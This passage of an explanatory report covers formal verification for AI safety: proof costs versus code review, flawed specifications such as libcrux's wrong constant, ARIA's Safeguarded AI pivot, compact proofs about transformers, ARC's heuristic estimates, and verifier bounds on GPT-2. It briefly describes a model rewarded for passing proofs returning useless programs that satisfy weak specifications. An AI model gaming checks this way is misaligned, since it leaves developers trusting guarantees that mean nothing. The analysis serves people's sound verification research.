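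None of the projects above built the same software with and without proofs, so they don't give a measured value for *P*/*B*. The closest to a direct comparison is a remark by Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt, quoted in the Lean presentation: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." If he is right, proving no longer delays that project. But he is describing code that engineers write for a demanding purpose, and an agent may write ordinary code much faster.

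### Proof as a substitute for review

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that the comparison should include human review. Somebody has to check AI-written code before people rely on it, and he would rather have the AI prove that the code is correct. People would then read the specification but not the program, much as programmers seldom read the machine code a compiler produces.

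Let *R* be the cost of reviewing the code and *S* the cost of reviewing the specification. A careful developer pays *B* + *R* without a proof and *B* + *P* + *S* with one, so the proof saves money if

*P* + *S* < *R*

People don't review code any faster when models write it faster. The Bun port took 11 days to code, but at 100 lines an hour, reviewing it would take more than 5,000 hours, or about three person-years. Sun and colleagues' proof cost less than $500, the price of five hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Kleppmann's argument is convincing for a library like the one they verified, with its contracts already written.

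The case for replacing code review with proof is weaker when the specification is long relative to the program. seL4's specification has 4,900 lines, and its C code has 8,700. If both take the same time per line to read, reading only the specification saves 44% of the review, and the proof has to cost less than that saving. Philipp's agents also made mistakes that a correct proof didn't reveal, so a developer can't drop every other check. Kleppmann accepts that writing specifications takes expertise and careful thought, but expects it to be much less work than writing proofs by hand.

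A competitor may also skip code review entirely, in which case *R* is zero and the proof is an extra cost again. Kleppmann observes that users, not developers, bear much of the cost of bugs, which is one reason verification stayed rare. A law or a demanding customer could make developers pay for careful review, which would make proof more competitive.

For an AI developer, the software around a model is also only a small part of the total cost. Suppose training a model costs $100 million, and the software that confines it costs $1 million to write and $9 million to prove correct. The proof then adds 8.9% to the total. If AI makes both the code and the proof 30 times cheaper but training costs the same as before, the proof adds only 0.3%, even though it still costs nine times as much as the code.

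## Specifications and world models after proof became cheap

Making proofs easier to produce helps only if someone has specified the right property to prove, because a proof of the wrong specification gives a useless guarantee.

Suppose a developer asks a model for a sorting program with a proof, but the specification requires only that the output be in order. The model can return a program that always outputs the empty list. A proof assistant would correctly accept the very short proof, because an empty list has no elements out of order.

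Adding a condition doesn't necessarily help. In each row of this table, the output must be in order and also meet the further condition.

| Further condition | Useless program that meets it | Output for 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Return the empty list | (empty) |
| Same length as the input | Return a zero for each element | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Same length, and every element comes from the input | Repeat the smallest element | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
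| Same length, and the same set of values | Keep one of each value and pad with the largest | 1, 3, 4, 5, 5 |
| Each value appears as often as in the input | None | 1, 1, 3, 4, 5 |

Someone who writes a sorting function knows what sorting is for, so they are unlikely to write any of these programs by accident. Human programmers therefore made up for gaps in specifications without noticing. A model that is rewarded whenever a proof passes has less incentive to make up for those gaps, and the useless programs are easier to prove correct.

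Assumptions can also make a specification empty. If a contract promises correct results only for lists with fewer than zero elements, every program satisfies it, since no such list exists. Two assumptions that contradict each other have the same effect and are much harder to spot in a long contract.

### A wrong constant in a verified library

Real specifications contain such mistakes. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes three errors in libcrux, a cryptographic library made by Cryspen. Symbolic Software sells security services, and the two companies were already in a public dispute.

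One error concerns ML-KEM, a key-exchange scheme that shrinks numbers by rounding them before it sends them. To restore a number *x* that was shrunk to *d* bits, the receiver multiplies it by 3,329/2^*d* and rounds to the nearest whole number. Computers round down when they divide whole numbers, so programmers first add half the divisor:

(3,329*x* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*, rounded down

The libcrux specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329, rounded down. That constant is correct for the opposite operation, which divides by 3,329. When *d* is 1 and *x* is 0, the specification gives 832, while the official standard gives 0. Symbolic Software claims that the two disagree on every input for all five values of *d* that it lists. The claim holds for four of those values, but when *d* is 11 the specification correctly restores 0 to 0.

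The program itself used the right formula, so the error in the specification didn't give any user a wrong result. Any attempt at a complete proof would have failed, because correct code can't match an incorrect specification, and the failure would probably have led somebody to the constant. But the project's build settings made the verification tool accept the link between code and specification without checking it, and the documentation still listed that part as verified.

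The other two errors survived for the same reason. The encryption specification left out a conversion step and so added numbers in two incompatible representations, though the code again did the conversion correctly. The other error was in a supporting lemma, which stated that values up to 4,095 fit in a single bit.

Shortly before, Cryspen had said that nobody had found a bug in its verified code, and that it would be very interested to hear of one that verification should have caught. Symbolic Software says Cryspen had also accused it of bad faith over an earlier list of vulnerabilities. Cryspen replied that one of these was in a fallback routine for particular processors and another was in an unverified wrapper. Symbolic Software objects that the reply did not address four more, including a counter that could return to zero and expose messages.

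Cryspen has a case on the narrow point, because all three later errors are in specifications and proofs, not in code that runs. But people choose verified software because somebody has checked the link between the code and the standard, and here the default build skipped that check. Strict automatic checks like the ones Sun and colleagues added to CryptoProver would catch this failure. They wouldn't help if the code and the specification contained the same wrong constant, which is a real risk when one model writes both.

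### A correct theorem beside a different paper

A formal proof can also differ from the explanation that people read. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result as a paper and as Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds that they don't match. In one lemma, OpenAI's paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code bounds the effect of pressure with a different formula, derived by a different argument.

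They reproduced the effect with school algebra. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of this and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof relied on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The model found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted. Nothing in this process compares the accepted proof with the original text.

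Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team found the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI confirmed it. OpenAI suggested that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

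This is a milder problem than a wrong specification, because the formal theorem was the intended one. It would matter more for a safety case, where a developer might publish a machine-checked proof together with a readable account of why the system is safe. Regulators would then rely on an account that no software had checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. To resolve an ambiguity, a translator may have to solve a problem even harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, and no algorithm can do that for every program. Like the NP-completeness result for neural networks, this claim concerns the worst case, and engineers may never need to formalise a requirement nearly that hard.

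Disputes over the theorem itself are closer to what alignment researchers face. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's proof solves the Clay Institute's problem about fluids as written, but not the version many experts have in mind. The proof depends on an external force, and it isn't clear that anyone can extend the method to a fluid without one.

A similar dispute arose in October 2026, when OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code establishes only a weak kind of existence. The official description of the prize problem doesn't accept that kind without further properties. Woit is a hostile critic, and the physicists who released the code published a validation with it. But he objects to what OpenAI said it had proved, so his complaint could hold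 even if every step of the proof is correct.

### How well models write specifications

If people find specifications hard to write, models might write them instead. Several benchmarks from 2025 test how well models do this for small programs. Verina has 189 tasks in Lean and scores the code, the specification and the proof separately. A specification is sound if it rejects every wrong output and complete if it accepts every right one. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model tested, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks, a sound and complete specification for 51.0%, and a valid proof for only 3.6%.

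CLEVER has stricter standards for specifications. In each of its 161 problems, the model has to write a specification that matches a hidden one, then write a program and prove that it meets the specification. CLEVER excludes specifications that give away the program or that a trivial program could satisfy. All the language models and agents tested struggled to complete both parts.

In each of VeriBench's 113 tasks, a model must turn a Python program into a Lean version with tests, theorems and proofs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers compiled for 12.5% of the tasks, and an agent that revised its own attempts reached nearly 60%. However, a file can compile and still contain a useless theorem, so these figures are weak evidence of specification quality. On VerifyThisBench, where models work from a description in ordinary language, o3-mini passed less than 4% of the time.

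All these scores come from models that were far worse at proving than those of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. The Verina results still show where the difficulty lay in 2025, when a model was many times more likely to write a good specification than to prove that its code met one. Models have improved so much at proving since then that they could now be worse at writing specifications, even if they have become better at that too.

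The tasks are also easier than the ones in alignment, because whoever writes a benchmark problem already knows what the program should do. VeriEquivBench, with 2,389 problems, replaces the human reference specification with a formal test of equivalence, which allows many more answers to be graded. But somebody still has to know what the program is for, and no benchmark could include a hidden correct definition of "does not harm people".

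### Testing a specification with proofs

Cheap proofs offer a partial remedy, because a developer can now afford to investigate a draft specification before relying on it.

One way to check a specification is to state a consequence that any good specification should have and ask a prover to prove or refute it. A sorting program's output, for example, should be as long as its input. If the draft specification requires only that the output be in order, the prover can refute the claim about length with a program that always returns the empty list. Finding the libcrux error would not have required a prover. Restoring zero should give zero, but a single calculation shows that the specification gives 832.

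A developer can also ask whether any two programs that meet the specification must always give the same output. For lists of numbers, the full sorting specification passes this test, and every weaker draft in the table fails it. But a specification can fail this test without being wrong. seL4's abstract specification deliberately lets the scheduler pick any ready thread, so a developer would have to decide whether each difference matters.

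To check for contradictory assumptions, the developer can have the prover try to derive a falsehood such as 0 = 1 from them. If the prover succeeds, the assumptions can't all be true, so the contract guarantees nothing.

Lwin's system cost an average of $4.72 per competition problem. At that rate, a hundred such checks would cost less than $500. Some would remain unsettled, but even a few refutations could justify the expense.

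The people who do this work still consider human review essential. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a chapter of the online book on the verification language F*, describes two projects of more than 100,000 lines each, in which agents wrote both a program and its proofs. One program is a garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory, for the programming language OCaml. The other is an implementation of TLS 1.3, which secures web connections. The chapter warns that agents can produce far more than people can review, and that somebody must still check carefully that what is proven matches what is intended. It advises choosing the main abstractions carefully so that people can understand the result. The TLS program also exchanged messages successfully with OpenSSL, a widely used library, which is some outside evidence that the specification describes the right protocol.

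Like ordinary tests, these checks catch only the mistakes somebody thought to look for, although each check covers every input. The method also works best where people agree on the consequences. Nobody disputes what should happen to zero, but people would disagree about many of the consequences listed for "does not manipulate the user".

Even so, people often recognise a bad outcome more easily than they can define a good one. A prover can help by finding behaviour that a draft specification allows but its author would never accept. The author then tightens the draft and tries again. Each round improves the specification, but repeating the process can't show that it is finished.

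### Requirements that fit on a slide

Some requirements are short enough to check by eye. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), in *Why Lean?*, gives the example of zlib, a compression library written in C. A general-purpose AI converted it to Lean and proved that

decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*

for every compression level and any data smaller than about a gigabyte. In words, decompression always recovers the original.

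Even this theorem has a gap like the one in the sorting example. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy the equation without saving any space. The theorem also doesn't require that other programs be able to read the compressed file. The Lean version did pass the library's test suite, which provides evidence on points the theorem leaves open.

De Moura presented zlib as a model for Signal Shot, a project to verify the messaging app Signal. Under the plan in his slides, dated 1 April 2026, the tool Aeneas would translate Signal's Rust code into Lean, and people and AI would then prove the translation correct. He argued that the barrier was now the readiness of the tools around AI rather than the ability of AI itself.

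This is plausible for secure messaging because cryptographers have spent decades defining what an attacker must not be able to do. One common requirement, which people can write down exactly, is that someone who sees every message on the network but has neither phone's secret keys can't distinguish the key the phones agree on from a random number. In the DeepMind project on Signal's core cryptographic code, people reviewed every specification, so the specification claim largely no longer applies to this part of the app.

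However, users want privacy, and the requirement covers only part of it. The definition leaves out an attacker who steals an unlocked phone or photographs the screen. An attacker may also learn a secret by measuring how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses, and a proof that the code computes the right function does not rule that out. Whether such attacks are possible depends on the world in which the code runs.

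### What a proof about a power grid assumes

In a physical system, far more of the guarantee depends on such questions. Suppose a grid runs at 50 cycles per second, and equipment starts to disconnect if the frequency falls below 49.2. An AI controls batteries that replace the missing power one second after a power station fails.

In a simple model, a shortfall of *P* megawatts makes the frequency fall by *P*/*K* every second, where *K* measures how strongly the grid's heavy spinning machines resist a change of speed. The batteries take over after one second, so the total fall is also *P*/*K*. If *P* never exceeds 1,000 and *K* is never below 2,000, the frequency falls by at most 0.5. A proof assistant can confirm that the grid always stays within its limit under these assumptions.

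A proof can't confirm that its assumptions hold. If two power stations fail together, *P* might be 1,800 and the fall 0.9. If solar panels replace half the spinning machines, *K* might drop to 1,000, and a single failure could then cause a fall of 1. The theorem is still true in both cases, but it no longer describes the grid in use.

Engineers can assume less, as with the lorry on a wet road, but they then need faster batteries, which cost more. If *P* can be as high as 1,800 and *K* as low as 1,000, the frequency can fall by 1.8 every second, so the batteries must respond within 0.44 seconds instead of one. The new limits on *P* and *K* are also assumptions, based on measurements, maintenance records and judgements about which failures can coincide. Making proofs easier to produce does not make any of these easier to obtain.

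A chemistry laboratory is harder to model. Suppose an AI plans experiments and the specification is that no flask ever exceeds a certain temperature. The world model then has to include every possible reaction and the heat it gives off. The proof doesn't cover reactions the model omits, or the effects of unmodeled residue from the previous experiment. The model is most likely to be incomplete in new research, because chemists run those experiments to find out what happens.

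Provers can still help with world models, much as they do with specifications. They can reveal contradictions between assumptions and check whether past measurements fit the model. These checks can show that a model is wrong, but not that conditions will stay the same.

Building the model also requires knowledge that often nobody has written down. *Safeguarded AI*, the web page for the British funding agency ARIA's programme of that name, describes a team that studied medicine supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry to build its mathematical models and find useful applications.

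### The Safeguarded AI programme changes course

ARIA set up the £59 million programme under David Dalrymple to test ideas from the guaranteed-safe framework. It originally had three strands. The first would build mathematical tools for world models, specifications and proofs. In the second, a non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning that would use those tools. The third would apply the resulting gatekeeper to areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

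Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview published on 28 November 2025, why the agency had cancelled the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. Every leading model of the past 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. He now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities by default, so a team devoted to developing those abilities seemed much less valuable. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would select nobody.

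ARIA decided instead to widen the tool-building strand, which was originally meant to provide assurance for AI that controls physical systems. The new scope added software and hardware verification, groups of AI agents whose work people can audit, and more informal kinds of knowledge. Dalrymple explained that he expected AI to change society sooner, so the programme needed results sooner, and that feedback comes much faster in information technology. He also wanted tools that would let people oversee AI systems as they carry out longer and more complex research on their own.

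His "current leading hypothesis" for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections across the internet. Many connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires but now run over the internet, where more attackers can reach them. ARIA planned to release its tools openly, partly so that AI companies could use them to train models that are better at formal reasoning.

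ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of its work on physical applications as well. That work was meant to show how to offer AI to users with much less risk than a general chat service. ARIA said that AI had advanced faster than it projected, which falsified its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. It considered guarantees most urgent in cybersecurity. Projects already under way would continue to their scheduled end.

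The revised thesis of May 2026 has two strands, one for tools and one for applications, with cybersecurity as the main focus. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. In a funding call that closed in July, ARIA asked applicants what the most ambitious security-critical systems are that people can verify today. ARIA says that under the rolling call that followed, teams build components for real use in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each component. ARIA has promised to name the winners of the earlier call in the coming months, so it is not yet clear what the new strand can verify.

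ARIA's stated reasons for the change do not include world models being too hard, and ARIA still lists grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials among its possible demonstrations. But because of the change, the programme will probably produce less evidence about physical systems in the near future. A firewall handles packets and keys, which a formal specification can represent exactly. A proof about a firewall still needs a description of what an attacker can do, which ARIA requires applicants to state clearly.

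## Proofs about learned components since 2023

A trained neural network has an exact formal description, as a data packet or a cryptographic key does. Anyone could write down its numbers and arithmetic in Lean. But developers have still proved almost nothing useful about how large networks behave, and better provers may not change that. A proof someone wants can be missing for four reasons.

| Why there is no proof | Example | What would help |
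|---|---|---|
| Nobody has stated the property | "The assistant never manipulates the user" | A specification |
| The property is false | The collision-avoidance network that disagreed with its lookup table | Retraining the network or weakening the property |
| The property is true, but every known proof is too long | Robustness of a large image classifier on an image where it does hold | A new method, or a network that is easier to verify |
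| A short proof exists, but nobody has found it | The limit of 1.5 on the two-unit network, for a verifier that bounds each unit separately | A better prover |

Reducing the compute needed for proof search helps directly only when a short proof exists. The search can also help indirectly by exposing a bad specification or an input that violates the property. But a developer learns very little from a failed search, because the prover would find no proof whether the property was false or its shortest proof was too long for any computer to store.

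### A transformer that finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to shorten proofs about a network by first working out how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover from a network's weights the method it learned in training. If it succeeds, a verifier has something like the reasons a programmer would have had in mind when writing a program.

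Their network is a tiny transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and the copies were right on 99.92% of all possible lists, on average. The property to prove was a lower limit *b* on this accuracy:

share of all 64^4 lists on which the network returns the largest number ≥ *b*

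Robustness concerns small changes to one chosen input, whereas this property concerns every input the network can receive.

Each proof consists of a program that calculates *b* from the weights and a mathematical argument that, whatever the weights are, the program never returns more than the true accuracy. Most of a proof's length is the record of the program's run, so Gross and colleagues measure length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run. A program that always returns 0 gives a very short proof of a worthless bound. A brute-force program that tries all 16.8 million lists and counts the right answers gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations.

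The weights suggested a shorter proof. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each item in the input affects the answer. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so in a list containing 50 and 60, the 60 gets more than 200,000 times as much as the 50. The network then copies the numbers into its answer in proportion to their attention, so the answer is usually the largest number. Lists with close numbers are harder. In the list 59, 59, 59, 60, for example, the 60 gets only slightly more than half of the attention.

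The first shortcut works because attention blends contributions from the numbers in a list. Suppose 63 is the largest number, 5 comes last, and the network answers correctly on every such list made from 63, 5 and 10, and on every such list made from 63, 5 and 20. Then blending 10 and 20 can't cause an error either, so the network must also be correct on the list 10, 20, 63, 5. The program therefore only has to check lists with at most three different values: the largest, the last (which matters because the network gives its answer at that position) and one other. There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations of these values. This proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

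To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues had to avoid checking every combination of three values. They bounded different parts of the network separately and assumed the worst case for anything they couldn't explain.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Lists with at most three values | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Parts bounded separately, with a correction | 2 million | 70.2% |
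| Parts bounded separately, without the correction | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplified weights, with crude bounds on the remainder | 4 million | 0.0003% |

Invented numbers can illustrate the correction that doubled the bound. Suppose one part of the network contributes 10 in case A and 0 in case B, while another contributes 0 in case A and 10 in case B. The total is always 10. Taking the minimum of each part separately gives a bound of 0 + 0, which proves nothing. If the predictable average of the second part is added to the first before taking minimums, the bound becomes 10, which equals the total.

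Understanding a network saves more work as inputs get longer. By Gross and colleagues' formulas, lengthening the input from four numbers to ten would multiply the work of brute force by about 170 billion, but the work of the three-value proof by only about six. The bounds from the shorter proofs also depended on how accurate the understanding was. Some of these proofs replaced the attention weights with a single simple pattern, and their bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose weights were closer to that pattern.

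### Small errors that add up

The simple pattern never fits exactly, and the misfit looks like noise. Gross and colleagues found that this noise was small in practice. But when they simplified each matrix behind the attention pattern and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the resulting bound on accuracy trivial.

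To see why, suppose that a calculation adds up 10,000 unexplained errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 1 in either direction. A proof can't assume that they are random, so without further knowledge it has to allow for any total from −100 to 100. The next layer of a deep network then starts from that inflated range. Gross and colleagues could avoid the problem in one layer by multiplying out the matrices and looking at the result, but a short proof was supposed to make that kind of work unnecessary.

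They suspect there is often no short explanation, at least none people could read, for why the noise in a network doesn't build up. If so, a true property may have only long proofs, and a better prover would not find a short one.

Later researchers applied the method to modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock (9 + 5 = 2), and to group operations, which generalise this to other ways of combining things, such as turning and flipping a square. According to the summary in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the proofs still gave informative bounds for networks doing these more interesting tasks, and more detailed explanations gave better bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations of networks, which is a more modest use than certifying that a system is safe. A good explanation should make the proof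 shorter, the bound tighter, or both.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* identifies the difficulty of writing such proofs, which had been written by hand, as the key bottleneck for larger models. This is the best opportunity for language-model provers in this line of research. They could try hundreds of ways to bound a network and keep whichever gave the best result, but they would still need to be given a good explanation of the network or find one. All these tasks have a right answer that fits on one line, so it was never difficult to state the property to be proved.

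### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest addressing the noise problem by replacing worst-case assumptions with heuristic arguments about the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, paid for their work and is pursuing this alternative itself. In 2022 Christiano and two colleagues asked whether there is a general way to reason deductively to an estimate instead of a proof.

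Suppose that a network does something dangerous only when two of its units are both active, and that each is active on 1% of inputs. With no other information, one can prove only that the danger arises on between 0% and 1% of inputs. A heuristic argument starts from the presumption that the units are independent, which gives an estimate of 0.01%. If the danger requires ten such units, the estimate falls to 1 in 10^20, while the provable limit is still 1%. But if the ten units turn out to be copies of one another, the true figure is 1%. Unlike a correct proof, such an estimate can change when somebody notices a new fact about the network.

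ARC's newest results concern networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output over random inputs. The usual method is to run the network on many inputs and average the results. If each layer has *n* units, one run takes about *n*² operations, and an error of about ε requires about 1/ε² runs, so the total work is about

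*n*²/ε²

Their method calculates how the weights transform the whole distribution of inputs, layer by layer, without running the network on any of them. It tracks statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the units' averages, the second-order ones measure how much the units vary separately and together, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve. For networks of fixed depth and a certain class of units, Wu and colleagues proved that the computation required can fall to about *n*/ε² when the required error is small enough, which is *n* times less than sampling needs.

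They tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 units in each layer. For the same amount of computation, its mean squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling, although the theory predicts that it would outperform sampling again in wider networks.

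The results on rare events are the most relevant to safety, because Christiano worried in 2018 about failures too rare for any search to find. Wu and colleagues gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that much computation is nearly useless for events with a chance much below 1 in 5,695. Their method estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller, around 1 in 570,000, with a typical error of less than 30%. A developer could train a network to lower the estimated probability of a disaster, so that it learned to avoid one that never occurred in training.

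So far this is a hope, because the method has good guarantees only for random networks, and trained ones remain an open problem. Training creates hidden dependencies between units that the presumption of independence does not account for. Wu and colleagues expect that a method for trained networks would need a record of the training process. They did use their estimates to train a very small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The theorem limits only the average error over many random networks, so it gives no guarantee about a particular one.

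ARC conjectures more broadly that reasoning about a network's mechanism, given its training history, can always match or beat sampling. Wu and colleagues call this bold. It would mean, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. If the conjecture is true, ARC might get useful estimates for networks too large for any proof. However, someone would still have to define the dangerous event as a formula, and a gatekeeper that requires certainty could not use an estimate.

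### A verifier written with Claude

Researchers who kept to worst-case proofs held their annual contest in July 2026. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools, and α,β-CROWN came first again. Developers at Stony Brook University created the second-place tool, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An older tool from the same university, nnenum, came eleventh, though it ran without a graphics processor.

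A language model can thus help to verify networks by writing the verifier, and this may matter more than having it write proofs one at a time. Vibecheck combines several known techniques with a fast procedure for splitting cases that its developers describe as "maybe new". But vibecheck is a large program written by a language model, and no small trusted checker confirms its answer when it reports that a property holds. The contest gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one, but a false claim that a property holds is exposed only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A high rank is good evidence, though not proof, that vibecheck is reliable.

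The organisers also fixed a flaw in how they judged counterexamples. Earlier contests accepted inputs that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance, to allow for rounding errors. In principle, one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, an input had to meet the specification's limits exactly. In cases very close to the boundary, the result can still depend on the software used, because the reference run of the network is also rounded.

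A new version of the contest's specification language can describe several networks at once, or one network applied to several inputs, so it can express properties like the global robustness that Katz and colleagues wanted to prove. The 2026 contest included two new sets of problems of this general kind for the collision-avoidance networks.

Size has changed less. The largest network in the contest is still VGGNet16, as it was in 2022.

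| Networks in the 2026 contest | Parameters | Input values that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,000 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Collision-avoidance networks | 13,000 | 5 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |

GPT-3 is about 1,300 times the size of VGGNet16 and more than two million times the size of the largest verified vision transformer, whose design is closer to GPT-3's. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the gap to the best current models is unlikely to be smaller. The properties proved are also still narrow, and *CTBENCH* (2024) showed that networks trained to be easy to verify still lost a lot of accuracy.

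### Formal bounds inside GPT-2

Researchers have begun to apply verifiers to parts of real language models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the substitute networks that researchers often use to interpret these models. The units of a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train a substitute network to imitate one layer with few units active at a time. They then give each unit of the substitute a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". The labels describe the model only if the substitute computes nearly the same thing as the layer.

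In one example, a safety auditor sees from the labels that a request is about cultivating a pathogen. When someone replaces a word with a synonym, the strongest labels are about workplace culture instead, so the auditor would let the request through even though its meaning hasn't changed.

Ladner and Althoff looked for a proven limit on the mismatch between a layer and its substitute. For a sentence and its paraphrases, they built a region *H* that contains the model's internal states at that layer, along with everything in between. The property is

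|layer(*h*) − substitute(*h*)| ≤ δ for every *h* in *H*

with the limit applying to each output separately. This is an attractive specification because it compares two networks and needs no definition of harm. A verifier can treat the two as one larger network that outputs the difference.

They obtained limits for every layer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In an early layer, one type of substitute typically stayed within 1 of the original. That isn't especially close, since paraphrasing a sentence can change the model's own internal values by as much. Later layers were worse. Deliberate attacks also found larger mismatches there, so the verifier's loose bounds don't explain the result. The claim that the substitute is faithful is false in those layers, so no prover could prove it.

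Retraining worked better. Ladner and Althoff trained one substitute with verification in mind, which lowered the proven limit on its mismatch by about 90%. But when a sentence was paraphrased, they could guarantee a place among the strongest labels for only two or three of its original top 20. Part of the problem is GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed in 21% of cases when one word was replaced by a synonym.

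None of this is a proof about the whole model, because the verifiers don't yet scale that far. Ladner and Althoff propose to verify each block of layers separately and then link the results. The link holds if everything one block can output lies within the region for which the next block has been verified. Their regions are still too small, by a factor of about five at the layer they examined most closely. Larger regions would allow the results to be linked but would also loosen the bounds.

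They used AI tools to write code and to formalise the paper's proofs in Lean. Those proofs cover the mathematics of the method, but the verification software is checked only by ordinary tests, so a bug in it could still produce a wrong limit.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

Two recent papers argue that guarantees about advanced AI are impossible in principle, but their arguments depend heavily on their definitions. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim (though it may answer "don't know"), trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

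The proof adapts arguments by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Suppose that the system, *A*, judges whether programs always stop. Write a program *G* that asks *A* about *G* itself:

- If *A* answers that *G* always stops, *G* runs forever.
- If *A* gives any other answer, *G* stops at once.

If *A* answered that *G* always stops, it would be wrong. A safe *A* therefore never gives that answer, and so *G* does stop. Anyone who trusts *A* can follow this reasoning and know that *G* stops, but *A* can't give that answer. People can therefore solve a problem that *A* can't, so *A* is not an AGI by this definition.

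The theorem is correct, but "safe" here means accurate, not harmless, so a system that gave accurate instructions for making a weapon would qualify. A later version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which describes the result better. It also extends the result to a checker that decides whether programs ever enter a harmful state.

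A gatekeeper must therefore refuse at least one harmless program. That is a performance penalty, but the theorem doesn't show that the penalty is large. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, though they speculate that general-purpose systems may encounter self-referential ones in practice. The human advantage is also limited, because it comes from assuming that *A* is accurate. A second AI that made this assumption about *A* could solve the same problem, though a new program would then defeat the second AI.

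*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no procedure for verifying alignment can be at once sound (never certify a misaligned system), complete (certify every aligned one) and tractable (run in time polynomial in the system's size).

Part of the argument relies on the NP-completeness result by Katz and colleagues. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, Rice's theorem rules out even slow procedures. Agarwal notes that deployed language models aren't strictly such systems, since their context and numerical precision are limited.

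The other part is much weaker as an objection to proofs. Agarwal's example is a system that outputs 1 for every input above a threshold θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different outputs only for inputs between those values, so a verifier that tries a limited number of inputs may not be able to tell them apart. But a verifier that can read the system's parameters can compare θ with 0.05 directly, without trying any inputs.

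Agarwal's definition gives the verifier access to the system itself, but the proof of this theorem assumes the verifier sees only the outputs it requests, as in testing. Proofs about networks use the weights, which is how two cases were enough to cover infinitely many inputs to the two-unit network. Agarwal also claims that this barrier would remain even if all NP problems had fast solutions. This is wrong for a verifier that reads weights, because a fast, sound and complete procedure would then exist for the ReLU networks and specifications that Katz and colleagues studied.

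A developer also doesn't need completeness, because a procedure that rejects most aligned systems is still useful if it certifies one worth deploying. Agarwal acknowledges that sound and tractable procedures exist if one gives up completeness, and cites bound propagation as an example. Experiments such as those on certified training are then needed to measure how much capability a developer must sacrifice to get a certificate, since no impossibility theorem determines this.

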